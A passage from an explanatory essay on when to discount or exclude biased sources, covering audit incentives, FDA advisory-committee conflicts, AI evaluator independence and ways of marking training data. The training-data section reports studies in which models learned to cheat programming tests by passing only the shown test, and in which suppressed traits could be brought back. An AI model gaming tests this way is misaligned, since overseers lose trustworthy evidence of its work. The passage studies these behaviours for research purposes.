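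Each company therefore published something favorable to a competitor, and those findings are the most credible because they went against the company's own interest. The unfavorable findings need more care. Each company chose its own tests, probably including some it had used while developing its own models, which could give those models an advantage. Each also knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, so both had a reason to be gentle. Like the hospital's two vendors, neither would have gained from making AI companies in general look reckless.

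### Changing what the reporter stands to gain

So far, the reader has had to allow for the reporter's stake. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the stake instead. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

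The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned to a random sample of these plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the rules. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the terms of their work, not their character. The plants responded by polluting less.

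Duflo and colleagues tested most of these changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Many AI risks also have no equivalent of a smokestack's legal limit or of an emissions reading that a second technician can check. The change that may transfer best is making an auditor's next job independent of the auditor's verdict. AI developers could pay into a common fund that an outside body uses to pay randomly assigned evaluators. That body would need the power to require access, because a developer that could refuse an evaluator would keep much of its control over the choice. Few organizations can do the work, so evaluators would be drawn from a very short list.

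Random re-runs need less reorganization. Suppose an inflated safety score is worth $1 million to a developer, an outside body re-runs a random tenth of submitted results, and a re-run always exposes the inflation. A developer that is caught loses the $1 million and pays a fine. The fine must then exceed $9 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the body re-runs a fifth of results, that threshold falls to $4 million. The fine should apply only when the gap between the submitted and re-run scores is too large to be explained by chance. Otherwise, honest developers will be fined too.

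A re-run also corrects for luck. In the earlier example, the best of 20 scores averaged 79, but a re-run of the same test would average 70. A re-run can't reveal a test the developer never submitted, so the body would also need the list of planned tests.

Companies and lawmakers have begun to set terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic has also started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The financial terms remove some direct stakes, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

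Illinois has gone further. Its new law is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers can choose their own auditors and decide each year whether to rehire them, those auditors will be in much the same position as Gujarat's were before the experiment.

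## When is it better to exclude a source?

Excluding a source becomes attractive when the reader can't put a limit on its bias or won't allow for it, or when the source helps to make the decision as well as informing it. By the earlier break-even calculation, a reader who knows roughly how large the bias is will get a more accurate answer by correcting the report than by dropping it. This holds even for obvious candidates for exclusion, such as an auditor whom the audited company can dismiss or a rater on a vendor's payroll.

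### When the reader can't correct the bias

Nobody can correct for a stake they don't know about, or exclude a source because of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on new drugs from committees of outside experts, which also include patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the representatives at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that took drug-company money. At 11%, the money came from the maker of the drug under review, and representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form asks about such ties under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. A rule excluding everyone who declared a conflict would have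 missed representatives who didn't disclose their ties.

Strict exclusion can also encourage raters to hide their interests. A rater who will lose her work if she declares a stake has more reason to hide it than one whose ratings will count for less. It makes more sense to exclude people who refuse to say who pays them, or whose answer nobody can check, than people who admit to a stake.

If every available source has the same stake, excluding them all leaves the reader with only what she knew before. Suppose the hospital's estimate of an assistant's quality has an error variance of 4, and a hundred employees of the assistant's maker share a bias with a standard deviation of 5. Adding their corrected reports lowers the error variance only to about 3.45, while adding one disinterested rater with a noise variance of 4 would lower it to 2. The employees' reports are worth having if they are free,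 but the hospital shouldn't pay for a hundred of them.

A vendor that learns how the hospital corrects its scores can inflate them further. Strategyproof rules would prevent this, but they can be much less accurate. The hospital could instead ignore whatever the vendor can freely inflate and keep what the hospital can check. It would disregard the vendor's score of 9 out of 10 but read the test transcripts if it can reproduce them.

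Some readers won't discount a figure even after a warning, as Cain and Moore's anchoring experiment showed. An analyst can give the purchasing manager only a corrected figure. If there is no basis for a correction, the analyst should leave the figure out.

### When the source has a vote

Committees normally count all votes equally, so they can't give slightly less weight to a member with a stake in the outcome. Most of the evidence on what happens when such members vote comes from FDA committees.

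*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members stood aside only 22 times. The study then recounted the votes without the conflicted voters at 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but the outcome never changed.

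Much of the imbalance between 31 and eight may result from arithmetic rather than bias. If all 12 members of a committee support a drug and three of them leave, the margin falls from 12 votes to nine, regardless of why they supported it.

Comparing people at the same meeting avoids this problem. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely as the others to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). The link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor, even though they would seem to gain from a vote against the drug. The figure for ties to the drug's own maker came from only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to be useful. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a favorable attitude toward the industry, in which case that attitude, rather than the tie, would explain the member's vote.

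*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the data to early 2008 and found no evidence that members tend to vote for their own financial interest. Both studies need stake tags too, because Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the FDA commissioned the 2009 study.

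*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, did find a difference. It analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Its odds ratios compare the odds that a member with a given tie votes for the drug's maker with the odds for a member without ties. The last two columns below convert these ratios into probabilities for a close vote. They assume 13 independent voters, about the usual number in the data of Lurie and colleagues. Ten of these voters are assumed to be equally likely to vote either way, and the other three to have the tie in question.

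| Members' ties | Odds ratio | Chance that such a member votes for the drug | Chance of a majority for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 (may be chance) | 54% | 53% |
| The maker only | 1.49 | 60% | 57% |
| The maker's advisory board only | 4.97 | 83% | 72% |

A policy that treats all ties alike would therefore be too harsh on some members and too lenient on others. The closeness of the vote also matters. If the ten members without ties each had an 80% chance of voting for the drug, a majority would be about 97% likely without the three advisers and more than 99% likely with them. This helps explain why the recount changed no outcomes.

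At a 2005 meeting outside that sample, a committee voted on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. According to Lurie and colleagues, voters who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other voters. Without the votes of those who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

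These figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may choose advisers who already think well of the drug. If so, excluding those advisers would remove sincere supporters and bias the committee against the drug.

### What exclusion costs

The FDA can grant a waiver that lets an advisory committee member with a conflict of interest take part. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), another study for the agency, scored 124 members on an index of publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31. The study found 70 possible replacements for 17 members with waivers, all at least as accomplished on paper as the average member with a waiver. However, many would probably have needed waivers too, and nobody asked whether they were willing to serve.

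Publication counts don't show whether a committee has the knowledge it needs. Lurie and colleagues mention that one meeting on a diabetes drug's heart risks had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. But they note that seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so some committees could probably have found more experts without conflicts.

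Congress later restricted waivers, effectively excluding members with conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports that the law caused a sharp drop in average expertise and an unintended rise in votes for approval, though other things may have changed at the same time, including the drugs under review. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used a statistical model to separate skill from bias. They found that members with industry ties were more skilled and more biased, and that removing the ties would have had only a small effect on how they voted.

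It is harder to show that members with conflicts make *better* decisions. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015) found that these members were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it went on to approve a drug. But a member who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval. The institute that published the study had a Pfizer lawyer on its board.

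### Separation for the sake of public trust

An organization might exclude a source, even if doing so makes its decisions slightly worse, because people would otherwise reject those decisions. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed, and its commissioner cited low public trust. These representatives had no vote, but removing them could change what the other members heard.

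People can trust an exclusion only if they can see how it was decided. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) that the FDA withdrew its public guidance on judging members' financial conflicts in 2019 and still hadn't replaced it. For 17 meetings on opioids, the FDA issued 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. These totals are public, but people can't check the reasoning behind the decisions. An AI developer that drops raters for having a stake would have the same problem unless it published its rule and the number of raters it dropped.

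### Filtering or marking training data

Developers face a similar choice with the text they use to train language models. They can filter out undesirable text, or keep it and mark it as undesirable.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) tested a marking method called *conditional training* on small models. Software scored each sentence of the training text for qualities such as toxicity, then put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before the rest. The model learned which kind of text followed each marker, so the researchers prompted it with only the marker for acceptable sentences. Its writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers.

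The filtered baseline left out the worst documents and repeated the others to keep the amount of training the same. Filtering beat conditional training on only one of three tasks, writing Python code that follows a style guide. Marking individual sentences worked much better than marking whole documents, which is a reason to tag a rater's stake in each comparison instead of tagging the rater once.

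*Introspective X Training* (2026) more recently compared models trained on only the best text with models that also saw lower grades, with quality markers on all the text. Including the lower grades consistently improved performance, and the advantage grew with the amount of computing. Even without markers, low-quality text may do less harm than developers expect, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found training on it "surprisingly resilient".

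Filtering works well when the developer wants to keep the model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text. For their largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have.

*Inoculation prompting* marks the examples used in later training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming answers that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. They added an instruction to cheat in this way to each training question, then left it out when they used the model. The instruction is meant to make the model less likely to learn cheating as a general habit, because the question already asks for it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often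 than before training, even though every training answer cheated.

In another test, the training data falsely linked any mention of a restaurant's ambiance to a high rating. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern, but clean data would still have been somewhat better.

The method requires the developer to know the undesired behavior in advance, and it can be sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. The undesired behavior may also remain in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 still misbehaved under some harmless instructions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a user could bring back an unwanted trait by typing the plain-English label from training. Deleting what a model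 had learned from the flagged examples prevented this, but also removed much of the behavior the developers wanted to keep.

A marker that only the developer can use may avoid this problem. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special marker before hazardous biology text and trained the model to answer dangerous questions only when the marker was present. Without it, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9% on those questions, but only from 79.7% to 74.2% on general ones. Typing the marker into a question didn't help users get dangerous answers. The researchers compared their method with refusal training and ways of erasing knowledge, but not with filtering.

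Failing to mark a bad example seems to matter more than marking a good one by mistake. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that mistakenly marking good examples changed results comparatively little. Developers also cannot count on good examples to dilute bad ones, because clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports.

In these experiments, the developers marked text they already knew was undesirable. But a stake tag describes a rater whose choice may be sound, so the results apply only loosely to stake tags. The closest equivalent for preference data is the stake term β, which the developer also switches off after training.

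### Roles short of exclusion

Some FDA waivers let a member join the discussion but not vote. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports that two thirds of surveyed members would give experts with conflicts this role. Such experts can still share their knowledge, but they also keep much of their influence. The FDA considers a member's contribution to the discussion more important than the vote, according to a statement that Kanter and Mankowitz quote.

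Testimony can also be heavily slanted. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found that public speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in a drug's favor. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a company had flown a speaker to a meeting. Companies have little reason to fly in patients whom the drug harmed, so a committee that wants to hear from those patients has to find them itself.

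A developer can also cap a group's weight. Suppose a vendor's raters can supply at most 10% of the total weight, and the other raters split evenly between A and B. Even if all the vendor's raters dishonestly vote for A, its win rate rises only from 50% to 55%. A cap is useful when the size of the bias is unknown, but the developer has to know who belongs to the group.

A source can also suggest what to investigate, even if its claims don't count as evidence. For example, an auditor can try to reproduce a fault that a model has reported in its own behavior. The auditor should choose some of the tests independently, because otherwise a vendor could steer the audit toward appointment letters and away from medication notes.

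Finally, a developer can use interested raters for training but exclude them from the final test. Suppose a reward model has learned only to prefer whatever A writes. By the earlier figures, it would agree with the clinicians employed by A's maker 75% of the time, but with independent clinicians only 55% of the time. If the developer tested it against the first group's judgments, its favoritism would look like skill. The developer should reserve enough independent judgments for the test before using any for training if they are scarce.

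### Four cases

The hospital should keep the ratings from the vendor's clinicians but exclude them from the final test and from the vote on what to buy. It knows their stake, can estimate their bias from the shared batch, and has no other source on medication notes. But even after correction, A's true win rate on those notes could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so the hospital needs some independent clinicians to judge a sample before it buys. If the vendor refuses to let its staff judge shared documents, the hospital can't estimate their bias and would do better to drop their ratings.

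A developer should accept a bounty hunter's report and run the attack it describes. If the attack works, the flaw exists, whatever the hunter earns from it. As with any red-team report, someone with no ties to the hunter or the developer should rate its severity. But the developer should exclude bounty reports from any estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because hunters look for failures and don't report the attempts in which the model behaved well.

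Excluding an AI judge from the same family as a model it evaluates is often the simplest choice for a final ranking, since replacing an AI judge usually costs far less than replacing a clinician. If the ranking compares two families, the developer should drop the judges from both, because dropping only one leaves nothing to offset the other's bias. For routine scoring, the developer can keep a related judge and subtract its bias, as measured against human ratings. If the developer trains a model on the judge's scores, it should measure that bias again, because the model may learn to write whatever the judge favors.

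**An anonymous group suspected of coordinated voting.** Exclusion is easiest to justify in this case of the four. Suppose A wins 520 of 1,000 public votes, and 60 of its votes come from new accounts that chose A every time. Without those accounts, A has 460 of 940 votes, or 49%, and loses. The operator doesn't know the group's stake, and the group can get past a filter by opening more accounts or varying its votes.

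The operator could still be wrong, because 60 nurses who use both assistants might all have noticed the same fault in B. The operator could leave the 60 votes out of the ranking for now, publish the result with and without them, and restore the votes of people who verify their accounts. If A had won 600 of the 1,000 votes, it would still have 57% without the suspicious ones, so the operator could name a winner without deciding whether to count them. If the vote is meant to let the nurses help choose the assistant they will have to use, they are free to agree on a choice beforehand, as long as each is a real person who votes once.
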